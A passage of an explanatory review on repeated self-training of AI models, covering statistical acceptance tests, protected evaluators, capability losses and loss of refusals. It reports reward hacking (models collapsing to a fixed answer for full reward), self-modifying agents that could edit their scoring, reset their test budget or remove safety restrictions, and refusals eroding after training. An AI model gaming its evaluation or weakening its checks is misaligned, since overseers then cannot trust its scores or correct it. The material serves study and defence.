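The test's power is the probability that a real improvement passes. For 80% power and a true gain of two points, $\beta = 0.2$ and $\mu = 0.02$, and the formula gives about 50,900 problems at attempt 1 and 81,700 at attempt 10. These numbers are large mostly because the gain is small. Even a one-off test at the usual 5% level would need about 45,000 problems, and halving the gain quadruples the number.

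These figures are sufficient for this test, but other tests can need far fewer problems. The safety margin allows for the worst case, in which the two models disagree on almost every problem, whereas a candidate trained from the incumbent usually gets the same result on most of them. Suppose that in every hundred problems the candidate solves four that the incumbent fails and fails two that the incumbent solves. The other ninety-four don't indicate which model is better. A candidate with no real advantage would win about half of the six on which the models differ, while this one wins two thirds. An exact test that counts only these wins and losses, which Wu and colleagues use in their image experiment, reaches 80% power at attempt 1 with roughly 1,200 problems.

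For a three-point gain, even the cautious formula requires only about 22,600 problems at the first attempt, while the bound of Wang and colleagues requires about 460,000 to cover a whole family of models at once. Wu and colleagues draw new problems after freezing the candidate, so their test has to be valid for only one pair of models, but each attempt needs a new sample.

A fixed sample size also means that developers cannot check the results early. If they check after every hundred problems and stop as soon as the candidate passes, they are again running many tests. Wu and colleagues offer a test that allows early checks, in the form of a bet. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by $1+\lambda X_i$ after each problem, where $X_i$ is the difference in score and $\lambda$ is the fraction of the stake at risk. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a win for the candidate multiplies the stake by 1.2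 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the stake does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha_k$ is at most $\alpha_k$. The developers can therefore check at any time and accept the candidate once the stake reaches $1/\alpha_k$, which is 40 at attempt 1.

### Error rates and lost gains in experiments

Counting false acceptances requires knowing which changes are truly improvements. Wu and colleagues used a small problem where this can be known. A program estimates the areas under 36 curves by cutting each into pieces, and it can change only the number of pieces, which has seven possible settings. Its score is the fraction of the 36 estimates that fall within a given error tolerance. The researchers computed every result in advance but gave the acceptance rules only random samples. For each of two tolerances, they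 simulated 2,000 runs of forty rounds, with eight comparisons to screen each proposal and up to 1,024 more to confirm it. The results for a tolerance of 0.001 were as follows.

| Acceptance rule | Runs with at least one non-improving change | Average final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening alone | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a 5% test each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
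| Screening, then a test within the error budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Screening alone let harmful changes into three quarters of the runs, yet those runs finished less than two points behind on average, probably because later proposals could move the setting back. A language model that has lost its ability to use French can't recover it as easily unless someone kept the old weights. The table also provides no evidence that the error budget itself helps, since separate 5% tests made no errors either and needed fewer comparisons. At the stricter tolerance of 0.0001, screening alone had no false acceptances and ended with the same score as the budgeted rule, using less than a third as many comparisons.

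In a second set of simulations, the budget did reduce errors, but it also reduced progress. The candidates had known gains or losses, except for 30% that had no effect. Separate 5% tests accepted at least one non-improving change in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs, depending on the setting, while the budgeted rule did so in 0.15% to 0.2%. The rate for separate tests is far below the 87% calculated above because only about twelve of the forty candidates in a run had no effect, fewer than a third of those passed the screening, and the betting test makes fewer errors than its nominal rate allows.

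Nearly all the errors the budget prevented were changes with no effect. Under separate tests, at most one run in 2,000 adopted a change that did harm. The budgeted rule ended with a lower score than separate tests in all four settings. Where the largest available gains were big, it accepted 5.0 improvements per run instead of 5.4. Where they were small, it accepted 0.32 instead of 1.30 and lost about three quarters of the total gain.

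The budget caused only part of this loss. For a candidate with a gain of 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1, the betting test had 29% power at the 5% level and less than 5% power at the level used for attempt 10. The best possible test with the same 512 observations would have had 73% and 15%. A better test would help, but at attempt 10 no test could do well without more data. Wu and colleagues also prove that the number of acceptances is finite, and so progress eventually stops, if the shares add up to a finite total and there is a fixed limit on how strongly the evidence in any one attempt can favour a candidate. Their bound on the number of acceptances is extremely large for 512 observations and does not indicate when progress would stop in practice.

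Their experiment with a real neural network is much shorter. They trained an image classifier for 90 passes through its training data, then made three copies and trained each for another 20 passes with a different learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. The best copy became the candidate. In 25,000 paired comparisons, it was right where the incumbent was wrong 3,941 times, and the reverse happened 954 times. It replaced the incumbent with a gain of 11.9 points. The second candidate, trained from this new model, gained 0.4 points on the development images but won 401 test comparisons and lost 405, so the incumbent stayed. On 12,804 images not used in any decision, the accepted candidate raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, while the rejected one would have added 0.04 points.

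Each test took about half a minute of computing, compared with about four hours for all the training. Testing a classifier takes very little computing when there are plenty of labelled images, but long answers from a language model take more work to produce and mark. The experiment shows that the procedure can accept one change and reject the next, but two attempts are too few to measure an error rate. Neither decision was close enough to need the budget, and a separate 5% test would also have rejected the second candidate. The experiment did not involve self-training, since the images came with correct labels. The revised paper no longer counts some of the project's older results, on another image task and a simulated moon landing, as certified improvements, because the confidence bounds in the original graphics do not support that claim.

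### Small permitted losses that add up

A rule that requires a real gain every time cannot let the tested score drift downwards, apart from the permitted errors, but a damage check can. Developers don't expect mathematics training to improve translation, so they require only that translation not get much worse. Suppose they allow a loss of one point per round compared with the incumbent. If translation starts at 80% and loses exactly one point each round, every round passes, and after eight rounds translation has fallen to 72%, the same loss that a single bad update caused in the original example.

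Drug regulators call this effect bio-creep. A new drug may be approved because it is shown to be not much worse than an existing one, and the next drug may then be compared with the new one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the effect in updates to diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They scored each version on sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. A candidate had to be shown to be better on one of these and no more than five percentage points worse on the other.

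In one simulation, the developer kept proposing versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. In another, the proposals improved for fifteen steps, then alternated between getting worse for ten steps and getting better for ten. The table gives the average sensitivity of the final version.

| What the candidate is compared with | Gradual deterioration | Improvement, then ups and downs |
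|---|---|---|
| The last accepted version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every accepted version | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| No updates at all | 78.8% | 69.7% |

Comparing updates only with the last accepted version led to a loss of about seven points in the first case. Comparing them only with the original prevented most of that loss, but failed in the second case because nearly any deterioration was acceptable once the software had improved well beyond the original. That rule approved about forty-two updates, while the other two rules approved two or three.

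The translation check therefore needs both comparisons. With a fixed limit of one point below the original 80%, a second one-point loss fails. If translation later improves to 90%, the comparison with the incumbent prevents a sudden fall to 79%, but a decline to 79% one point at a time still passes both comparisons. Comparing the candidate with every accepted version, as Feng and colleagues do in their own rules, prevents this gradual decline too. Their check also accepts a candidate only when there is evidence that it performs well enough. If developers instead discard a candidate only when its loss is statistically significant, a small test set will miss most losses, because few differences are significant in a small sample.

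The stricter rules can delay good updates. In a third simulation, the developer retrained the same model on a growing set of patients. All the updating rules ended with a sensitivity of about 95%, but accepting every update without a test got there sooner. Its average sensitivity over the whole period was 92%, against 83% for the rule that compared each update with every accepted version. In a real hospital, the software would have missed illness in more patients while a better version waited for approval.

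Feng and colleagues limit bad approvals within a moving window of fifteen steps, so the error budget recovers as old tests drop out instead of shrinking permanently. But the guarantee holds only within each window. They conclude that a fully automatic rule cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit, and suggest a thorough review by human experts every couple of years.

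### Testing gain and damage together

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, whose first version went by the name Safe Harness, combine the two checks in one guarantee. Their subject is a system that rewrites its own scaffold. They divide the users' tasks according to whether the incumbent fails or succeeds. Let $L$ be what the candidate adds to the overall score through tasks that the incumbent fails, $D$ the average size of the change on tasks that it already solves, and $Z$ its failure rate. The estimated $L$ must be at least $\tau$, the estimated $D$ at most $\delta$ (here a permitted change, not an error rate), and

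$$\tau > \varepsilon_L + (1-\hat{Z}+\varepsilon_Z)(\delta+\varepsilon_D)$$

where $\hat{Z}$ is the estimated failure rate and each $\varepsilon$ is a margin for error in the corresponding estimate. The right-hand side treats the whole permitted change as if it were a loss. If the incumbent fails 40% of tasks, the permitted change is two points and each margin is one point, the candidate must add at least 2.8 points through the failed tasks. With high probability, every accepted change then improves the overall score, and the guaranteed gains add up from round to round.

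The rule assumes the worst about solved tasks, so it stops accepting updates once the incumbent's score reaches a ceiling. Cai and colleagues calculate this ceiling as $1-(1-Z)\delta-\varepsilon_\Sigma$, where $\varepsilon_\Sigma$ is the combined evaluation error. With a permitted change of two points and a combined error of three, the ceiling is about 95%, so the rule cannot approve any improvement to an incumbent that solves 96% of tasks, even a real one. A second rule from the same paper estimates the candidate's actual losses and can accept improvements above this ceiling, so the ceiling is partly due to the testing method.

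Both rules concern an average over all user tasks, which can hide the complete loss of one ability. If translation makes up 1% of the tasks that the incumbent solves, losing it entirely changes $D$ by no more than one point. A developer who cares about translation has to test it separately.

Testing each protected ability separately does not use more of the error budget, provided a candidate must pass every test. A candidate that damages one of ten abilities still has to pass the test for that ability, and its chance of doing so is at most $\alpha_k$, however many other tests it takes. But a good candidate also has to pass all ten. If it has an 80% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it passes all ten only 11% of the time. Checking many abilities therefore requires much more data per ability than checking a few, or the tests will reject most good candidates.

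### Fresh data and a protected evaluator

Wu and colleagues' guarantee applies to one declared score on one declared source of problems. If that score measures only mathematics, the guarantee does not extend to translation. Combining both abilities into one score may not help, because a large gain in mathematics could offset a loss in translation.

Developers may draw new random test problems from the same fixed collection for every attempt, as Wu and colleagues did with their images, but the guarantee then covers only accuracy on that collection. A model that had memorised the collection's answers would legitimately pass the test without being better at anything else.

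Self-training makes this condition harder to meet because the system can influence the data later used to evaluate it. For example, users who notice that a model has become good at algebra may bring it harder problems. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) builds on the rule of Wu and colleagues and subtracts an allowance for this kind of shift from the measured gain. He states that the combined method has not been proven safe, and notes that breaking a theorem's assumptions removes the guarantee but does not make the conclusion false.

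His system, SEA, also shows how easily such a rule weakens in practice. Its gate accepts candidates whose lower bound falls below zero by up to a set tolerance. Unless that tolerance is zero, small losses can pass and add up, as in bio-creep. Sengupta also found that a plausible formula for dividing the error budget, $\delta/(2k\ln^2(k+1))$, adds up to 1.69 times the intended total, so a developer who used it to set a 5% limit would get a limit of about 8.5%. He left the gate out of the live experiments because it took too long to run. SEA solved four or five more of 52 programming tasks than a control version in single runs with two strong language models, but these gains are not evidence about the gate.

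All of these rules need a protected evaluator. Wu and colleagues place the scoring program, access to the test data, the test itself and the record of the spent budget outside the part that the system may change. The record needs as much protection as the rest because, if a change resets the attempt counter to 1 each time, every candidate is tested at a level of 0.025, and the chance that one of forty useless candidates passes can reach 64%. Such changes can survive without any intent to cheat, since a search that keeps whatever raises the score will keep an edit that makes the scoring more lenient just as readily as one that improves the mathematics.

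*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a working system built on this principle. The agent may rewrite the code that runs it, so it could remove safety restrictions or get the answers without doing the task. The researchers therefore keep every safeguard in parts that the agent cannot modify, including isolated test environments and a scan for such shortcuts. They recommend the same arrangement for deployment, and reviewing the new code before it is used.

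The argument against fully protecting tests is that they go out of date. A fixed set of mathematics problems becomes useless once the model solves them all, and a faulty scoring program keeps rewarding wrong answers. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) therefore has separate rules for edits to a system's local evaluator, and allows them only when that evaluator's results diverge from those of a real-world one. This is more flexible than a fixed test, but it still requires an evaluator that the system cannot edit, or the system could create the divergence that permits the change.

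## Experiments on capability gained and lost in repeated self-training

The value of an acceptance test or a damage check depends on what self-training does to a model without one. Most experiments on this question use mathematics because a program can check the answers. They have produced steady gains, losses in the subject the model was training on, and several complete collapses.

### Training on correct, frequent or rewarded answers

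Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, in 2022. The model writes worked solutions to problems with known answers. A program keeps the solutions that end in the known answer, without checking the reasoning steps, and the model trains on those before the next round. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), STaR can also use problems that the model fails, by giving it the answer and having it write a plausible derivation.

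Majority-vote self-training does not require known answers. The model attempts each problem several times, the most frequent answer is treated as correct, and the model trains on the solutions that reach it. If the model gets a yes-or-no problem right in 60% of its attempts, the majority of nine attempts is right 73% of the time, and more attempts bring this closer to 100%. At 40% accuracy, the majority of nine is right only 27% of the time, and more attempts lower that figure further. On most mathematics problems the wrong answers vary, so the right one can win with less than half the votes, unless the model keeps making the same mistake.

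Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Yuxin Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the vote as a reward. An answer $y$ earns a reward $r(y)$ of 1 if it agrees with the majority and 0 if it does not. In the simplest version, the update for each answer depends on its advantage,

$$A(y) = r(y) - \bar{r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward for that problem. If six of eight answers agree, the average is 0.75. Those six have an advantage of 0.25, so training makes them more probable, and the other two have an advantage of −0.75, so training makes them less probable. Majority-vote self-training would simply discard those two. If all eight agree, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the weights, whether the answer is right or wrong. TTRL usually trains on the same problems that later serve as its test, though without their answers.

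### Three rounds with a frozen control

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) applied STaR and majority-vote self-training to Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. Each method ran for three rounds, with 256 new problems per round. Training adjusted a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged. In the majority-vote runs, the majority answer was correct for 91% to 95% of the problems.

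A loss can show up only on a problem that the model could solve before, and it is easiest to detect where the model's success was already uncertain. The researchers had the untrained model attempt 10,999 problems eight times each, and selected 1,163 that it solved in roughly half its attempts. Before training and after each round, the model then answered each of these problems 128 times. A problem became solved if at least 59% of the answers were right and unsolved if fewer than 41% were. Between those limits it kept its previous status. The limits come from

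$$\frac{1}{2} \pm 2\sqrt{\frac{1}{4k}}$$

with $k = 128$ answers. The square root is the largest standard error that a proportion can have with $k$ answers, so sampling noise rarely carries a problem across the whole gap. The starting status was less secure, because a problem counted as solved at 50%. One that started at 51% had to fall by only about ten points to count as lost.

To find out how many such losses occur without any training, Xu and colleagues evaluated the untrained model five times as a frozen control. They arranged the results in sequences of four to match the four evaluations of each trained model. In a typical sequence, the untrained model appeared to gain ten problems and lose eight. A control with only two evaluations had shown four apparent gains and five apparent losses, which would have made the trained models look worse by comparison.

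| Training | Problems gained | Problems lost | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (typical frozen control) | 10 | 8 | – |
| STaR | 149 | 106 | 55.0% → 60.6% |
| Majority vote | 145 | 88 | 55.0% → 59.0% |

Although STaR trained the model only on solutions with correct final answers, the model could no longer solve 106 math problems, about 15% of those it had solved at the start. Its average score rose by 5.6 points, so a developer who saw only the average would have missed these losses.

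Many of the losses were large. In twenty comparisons between evaluations of the untrained model, no problem's success rate changed by more than 23.4 points. STaR produced 58 losses larger than that, and majority voting produced 60, out of 88 losses in total for majority voting. The largest single losses were 78 and 75 points.

The number of lost problems also grew each round. With STaR, it rose from 48 after the first round to 98 after the second and 106 after the third. With majority voting, it rose from 33 to 59 to 88, while average accuracy peaked at 60.5% after the second round. An acceptance test that required higher accuracy would have rejected the third majority-vote candidate but accepted the first two, despite the problems they had lost.

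The decline of SEAL, the system that writes its own training data, built up in a similar way. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger and colleagues measured it by giving SEAL a stream of text passages, each of which triggered a new update. They had not trained SEAL to retain what it had learned, and meant the test as a baseline for methods that train for retention. The result therefore doesn't show how well a version protected against forgetting could perform.

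Whether STaR made Qwen3-8B better or worse overall depends on how much a lost problem matters. The scoring rule from *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* subtracts twice the fraction of the incumbent's solved tasks that the candidate loses. The trained model solves about 65% of the selected problems, but the penalty lowers its score to about 35, against 61 for the untrained model, so it would be rejected under this rule. Someone who cares only about the total would adopt it. The untrained model already got most of the lost problems wrong fairly often, so users could not have relied on it for them.

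Ordinary tests show almost none of this damage. Xu and colleagues used 200 problems from MATH-500, a standard test on which the untrained model already gets 83% of its answers right. STaR lost one problem and majority voting lost two, while the frozen control typically lost one. In three runs of a 200-question general-knowledge test, STaR's score rose by 6.3, 7.0 and 2.0 points and the majority-vote model's by 10.6, 2.0 and 1.5. The untrained model's score varied by several points between runs, so the gains are uncertain, but there is no sign that training on mathematics damaged general knowledge. The experiment supports a claim about hidden losses among borderline mathematics problems, but it does not reproduce the translation loss in the running example.

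Xu and colleagues warn against treating 106 in 1,163 as a general forgetting rate, because they chose the problems to make losses visible. The problems also come from a public training collection that was almost certainly in Qwen3-8B's training data, so some of the losses may be of memorised answers rather than reasoning ability. All their main results come from one model family and about 270 training steps.

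### Apparent changes in a model that has not changed

Researchers often evaluate a model on one answer per problem, with randomness turned off so that the model always chooses the most probable next word. Xu and colleagues tested the untrained model twice in this way on the 200 problems from MATH-500. Between the two runs, it appeared to gain six problems and lose nine. On the 1,163 borderline problems, it appeared to gain 100 and lose 120, more than STaR lost when they used 128 answers per problem.

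Most of this variation comes from the server, which processes requests in batches that differ from run to run. When the researchers sent requests one at a time, the number of changed verdicts on the 200 problems fell from 16 to 4. On one geometry problem, two answers from the same model were identical for 1,523 characters and then diverged, one ending in the correct 180 degrees and the other in 120. Testing with a single answer can also show a gain when the model has become worse, as it did on one algebra problem where the success rate had fallen from 13% to 2%. With 128 answers per problem, the same 200 problems showed one loss and no gains.

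Length limits cause a different error, because an unfinished answer counts as wrong. For comparison with self-training, Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on solutions written by a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. On the borderline problems this student lost 177 and gained 161, which makes it look more damaged than either self-trained model. But it had picked up the larger model's wordy style, and the share of its answers that ran into the limit of 2,048 tokens (words or fragments of words) rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. Among finished answers, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%, compared with 65.5% to 70.2% for STaR. This comparison may overstate the student's improvement if it mostly finishes the easier problems. Anyone who uses the student with the same limit does lose those answers, but a longer limit would be a better remedy than rollback.

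The same study also tested safety behaviour, first with ten requests that a safe model should refuse. The refusal rate appeared to drop by ten points after STaR training. The researchers then wrote 50 mild requests on subjects from fraud to self-harm, took four answers to each, and ran the whole test three times on the same saved models. The refusal rate changed by −5.0, −1.0 and −0.5 points after STaR, and by −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points after majority-vote training. The −11.5 result would have counted as statistically significant on its own.

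No larger test reproduced the ten-request result. But even a test with 50 requests can reliably detect only changes of about eleven points or more. Xu and colleagues therefore conclude only that any change is probably smaller than that, not that self-training left safety intact. Collecting more answers to the same 50 requests would help little, because answers to the same request tend to give the same result. The test also identifies refusals only by standard phrases near the start of an answer, so it would count a polite change of subject as compliance.

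Test results vary even for a frozen control. Some studies call a problem newly reachable if the untrained model failed it in every attempt and the trained model solved it at least once. By this standard, 7 of 25 problems counted as newly reachable when Xu and colleagues retested the untrained Qwen3-8B, which solved each of the seven only once in 128 attempts. Requiring two correct answers removed all seven, but across all 110 ordered pairs of eleven evaluations, the untrained model still passed the stricter standard on 5.8% of the problems it had previously failed. With only four evaluations, the estimate could be anywhere from 2.2% to 9.8%.

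The researchers' solution was to pool all eleven evaluations of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 answers per problem, and to test the trained model against that pool on each problem, adjusting for the number of problems tested. When they held out each evaluation of the untrained model in turn and treated it as if it came from a trained model, they found no improvements in any of the eleven cases. A study with several training runs needs no extra evaluations to use this method, because each run already begins by testing the same untrained model.

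Finding individual losses is still expensive. Each main run required about 600,000 answers to evaluate roughly 270 training steps, so most of the money went on testing, whereas the opposite was true of Wu and colleagues' image-classifier experiment. A developer needs something like 128 answers to every problem to notice that a model can no longer solve 106 of them while its average score has risen, but can notice with fewer that a model has stopped working.

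### The same training with a different seed

Xu and colleagues repeated both kinds of training with two more seeds. A seed is the number that starts a computer's random choices. In these experiments, it affects the initial values of the added weights, the order of the training examples and the answers the model samples. The gains and losses below are for the same 175 borderline problems in every run.

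| Method | Seed | Gained | Lost | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 0 | 27 | 19 | +5.6 points |
| STaR | 1 | 23 | 17 | +5.6 points |
| STaR | 2 | 22 | 10 | +6.9 points |
| Majority vote | 0 | 20 | 11 | +4.0 points |
| Majority vote | 1 | 19 | 29 | −2.8 points |
| Majority vote | 2 | 18 | 24 | −1.0 points |

On the first of three seeds alone, majority voting appears to do less damage than STaR, but on each of the other two it loses more capability than it adds. Its accuracy on AIME, a set of 60 hard problems from a mathematics competition for American school students, changed by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points across the three seeds.

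Ordinary error bars do not show how much results vary between seeds. For the first majority-vote run, the researchers calculated the ratio of lost to gained problems and estimated its uncertainty by resampling the test problems. The resulting interval was 0.46 to 0.79, but the ratio ranged from 0.55 to 1.53 across seeds. The interval reflects only how well the test measured one trained model, so it cannot be used to predict the ratio for another model trained by the same procedure.

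This weakens the case for testing a method once and then letting it run, but not the case for testing each candidate before accepting it. Such a test compares the actual candidate with the incumbent, so its result does not depend on how other seeds would have turned out. Three seeds are still very few, so Xu and colleagues declined to rely on their finding that pooling the two later seeds would give a statistically significant difference between the methods. STaR's steadier results suggest that known answers make self-training more reliable, but three runs are too few to establish that.

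### Collapse when the vote is the reward

Xu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a majority-vote reward. On the 175 borderline problems, the model gained 19 and lost 9, and accuracy rose from 53.0% to 58.3%. A second set-up used harder training problems, allowed answers four times as long and tested the model on AIME, but every run collapsed into endless repetition. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy, followed by the share of answers that hit the length limit.

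| Seed | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.6% / 4% | 20.8% / 18% | 6.4% / 24% | 19.2% / 76% |
| 1 | 17.6% / 4% | 0% / 100% | stopped | – |
| 2 | 18.3% / 5% | 29.5% / 47% | 9.0% / 96% | stopped |

An acceptance test based only on accuracy would have caught some of these failures. It would have rejected seed 1's first candidate, which answered nothing correctly, but accepted seed 2's first candidate, whose accuracy had risen by eleven points even though nearly half its answers were unfinished. Counting unfinished answers would have revealed the problem a round earlier. Seed 0 ended 1.6 points above its starting accuracy, so comparing only its first and last scores would have shown an improvement, even though the model now left three quarters of its answers unfinished.

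The votes were no better as a warning, because they did not reliably get worse when the model did. In seed 2's second round, the majority answer was right for 85.1% of the training problems, up from 77.9% in the first, and the average share of answers agreeing with it rose from 78% to 86%. Yet the model was useless by the end of that round. With seed 0, the vote did get worse along with the model, and by the third round it was right only half the time.

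All three runs used the same training problems in the same order, and their first-round votes were almost equally accurate. Xu and colleagues limit their conclusion to this configuration. They did not try smaller updates or use clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far a single update can change the model's behaviour.

Other work indicates that the problem is wider, at least over longer training. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to a problem towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can earn the full reward even more simply, by giving the same answer to every problem.

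The experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward, using 32 attempts at each of 16 problems per step. With two of the three training sets, accuracy on separate competition problems roughly doubled at its peak, matching training with known answers. With the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy rose for 400 to 600 steps to about three quarters of the final level of training with known answers, then collapsed. By step 1,200 the model was producing incoherent text followed by the answer 1, whatever the problem. Its reward jumped as its accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without doing the task the reward was supposed to measure.

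A 14-billion-parameter model from a later generation also collapsed on DAPO. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a three-billion-parameter model trained on science problems was answering 0 to unrelated questions by step 846 and earning the full reward. On one question, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar and then answered 0, so it still had the ability but had learned from the reward not to use it.

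Shafayat and colleagues tested three ways to prevent the collapse:

- They set aside 1% of the training problems, with known answers, and stopped when accuracy on these peaked. That kept performance on the other tests close to its best. It amounts to a simple acceptance test, and fewer than 200 problems were enough.
- They had the original model vote on all the problems beforehand and kept those answers fixed. Training then remained stable and did about as well as the best version with changing votes. The model could no longer influence its own marking, although any mistakes in the original votes remained.
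- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. The model did not collapse in three passes through them, though the researchers say it still might with more training.

They also found that training stayed stable without any of these measures when they used the 30 problems of a single AIME for both training and testing. The model soon settled on one answer to each problem, and its accuracy held up. Once all its attempts agree, the advantages are zero and training has almost no further effect. With a large training set, the model keeps encountering problems on which its attempts differ, and an easy way to make them agree is to give the same answer to every problem.

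As of October 2026, the question of when training without known answers works "remains unsettled", according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026). The paper reviews studies in which such training collapsed or lost correct answers, and others in which even spurious rewards produced gains.

### Smaller gains without collapse

Strozzi (2026) found no collapse with STaR in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*. The task was to write short programs that transform text such as names, dates and email addresses. A four-billion-parameter model saw two examples of a transformation and proposed eight programs. An exact interpreter then checked whether any of them also worked on examples the model had not seen. Strozzi calls the share of tasks with at least one working program the "ceiling". After each round, the model trained only on its own verified programs from that round,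 with no larger model involved.

Across four independent training runs, the ceiling on easy tasks rose by an average of 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On hard tasks it rose by 5.1 and then 2.8. These averages do not show accelerating improvement, although a more thorough evaluation of a single run had found a slightly larger gain on hard tasks in the second round (3.9 points) than in the first (3.2).

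Strozzi reports that self-training did not degrade the model's sampling. The training data became more varied, with the number of different working programs per solved task rising from 2.79 to 4.05. But in one run, the comparison changed when the model had 64 attempts instead of eight.

| Tasks and model | Ceiling with 8 attempts | Ceiling with 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, untrained | 46.0% | 68.0% |
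| Easy, after two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% |
| Hard, untrained | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| Hard, after two rounds | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The untrained model outperformed the trained model at 64 attempts in all four runs, on both sets of tasks. Training had made common successes more common and some rare ones rarer. This helps someone who asks for a few programs but hurts someone who can generate many and check them easily. Strozzi attributes the shrinking gains to the model running out of tasks within its reach. The loss of rare solutions may also have contributed, since STaR trains only on solutions the model finds.

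The AIME results of Xu and colleagues are similar. The untrained Qwen3-8B solved 22 of the 60 problems at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Training on the larger model's solutions significantly raised the success rate on 8 to 11 of these, depending on the seed, while each self-training run raised it on at most two. On the ten problems that the untrained model never solved, the difference was too small to be conclusive.

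Self-training thus seems mostly to make a model more consistent at what it can already do, at least over a few rounds. Strozzi cites a contrary result by Liu and colleagues (2025), who found that much longer reinforcement learning produced solutions to problems the original model never solved. His own experiment covers two rounds with one small model and one artificial programming language. He also suggests that the exact verifier may partly explain why the model gained little new ability, because it rewards only correct programs that the model has already found.

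### What could be predicted

The kind of failure was often predictable. A majority-vote reward encourages agreement, so a collapse into identical answers is an obvious risk, and it happened with several models. STaR improved Qwen3-8B's accuracy with all three seeds, but each time the model failed some problems it had previously solved. The drop in rare solutions occurred in all four of Strozzi's runs.

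In the majority-vote runs, the random seed determined whether fine-tuning on the vote raised or lowered accuracy, and whether reinforcement learning on the harder problems broke the model in the first round or the third. A rule such as "stop after two rounds" would have kept one of the three reinforcement learning runs from reaching its worst state, but would have come too late for the other two.

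Xu and colleagues predicted that majority voting would destroy more capability where its votes were less reliable, but this prediction failed. When they trained the model directly on the AIME problems, the vote was right only 26% to 30% of the time, yet the model lost nothing. It had solved only eight of the 60 problems beforehand, so it had little to lose. They now think that losses require both unreliable votes and problems that the model could already solve. This would explain why Lin and colleagues (2026), who used a weaker model, found that TTRL destroyed more than it taught. The explanation is plausible, but Xu and colleagues arrived at it after seeing the results and have not yet tested it on new ones.

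Developers can use these patterns to decide what to test, including borderline problems, unfinished answers and rare solutions, but not to conclude that a particular majority-vote candidate is safe to adopt. With STaR, results were similar enough across the three seeds that testing less often might be reasonable, although nine rounds of training on one small model are weak evidence for a general rule.

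## Experiments on safety behaviour after self-training

Developers train most chatbots to refuse harmful requests, such as those for working malware, and to be careful with things like suspicious links. A model doesn't need this behaviour to solve mathematics problems, so self-training on mathematics doesn't reward the model for keeping it.

The formula for side effects in the first section also applies to refusals. If a training step on a correct mathematics solution makes the model less likely to refuse to write malware, nothing in the mathematics data makes that refusal more likely again. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. If they are right, learning to start every answer by doing the task could be enough to make a model lose many of its refusals.

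A capability test won't reveal the loss of refusal behaviour, because it contains no requests that the model should refuse. The score may even rise, since a model that never refuses anything won't reject legitimate problems by mistake.

### The misevolution experiments

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call harmful side effects of a system's changes to itself "misevolution". To study self-training, they took models that other groups had trained and released, and compared each with the model it started from.

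Four of these models came from Absolute Zero, a method that uses no outside training data. The model proposes coding tasks and solves them. A Python interpreter checks the results, and the model earns rewards for correct solutions and for tasks it can learn from. The starting models were the general and coding versions of Qwen2.5, each at 7 and 14 billion parameters.

The researchers used four sets of harmful requests: HarmBench (400 requests), HEx-PHI (300), SALAD-Bench (about 21,300), and RedCode-Gen, which asks for 160 malicious programs. The first three columns of the table show the percentage of answers that an automatic judge rated safe, before and after self-training. The last column shows the percentage of requests the model refused.

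| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| General, 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Coding, 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coding, 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All fourteen safety scores fell, while the models became much better at mathematics and mostly better at programming. The smaller coding model's score on MATH-500 rose from 54.0% to 72.6%, but the number of requests for malicious code that it refused fell from 50 of 160 to one. This model would have passed an acceptance test based on mathematics.

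The largest losses were on RedCode-Gen, which prompts models to write Python functions and so resembles the tasks that Absolute Zero trains on. On the other three tests, scores fell by 3 to 12 points. Shao and colleagues also report a decline in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model after training on planning tasks from AgentGen, a method in which a language model generates the tasks and their environments.

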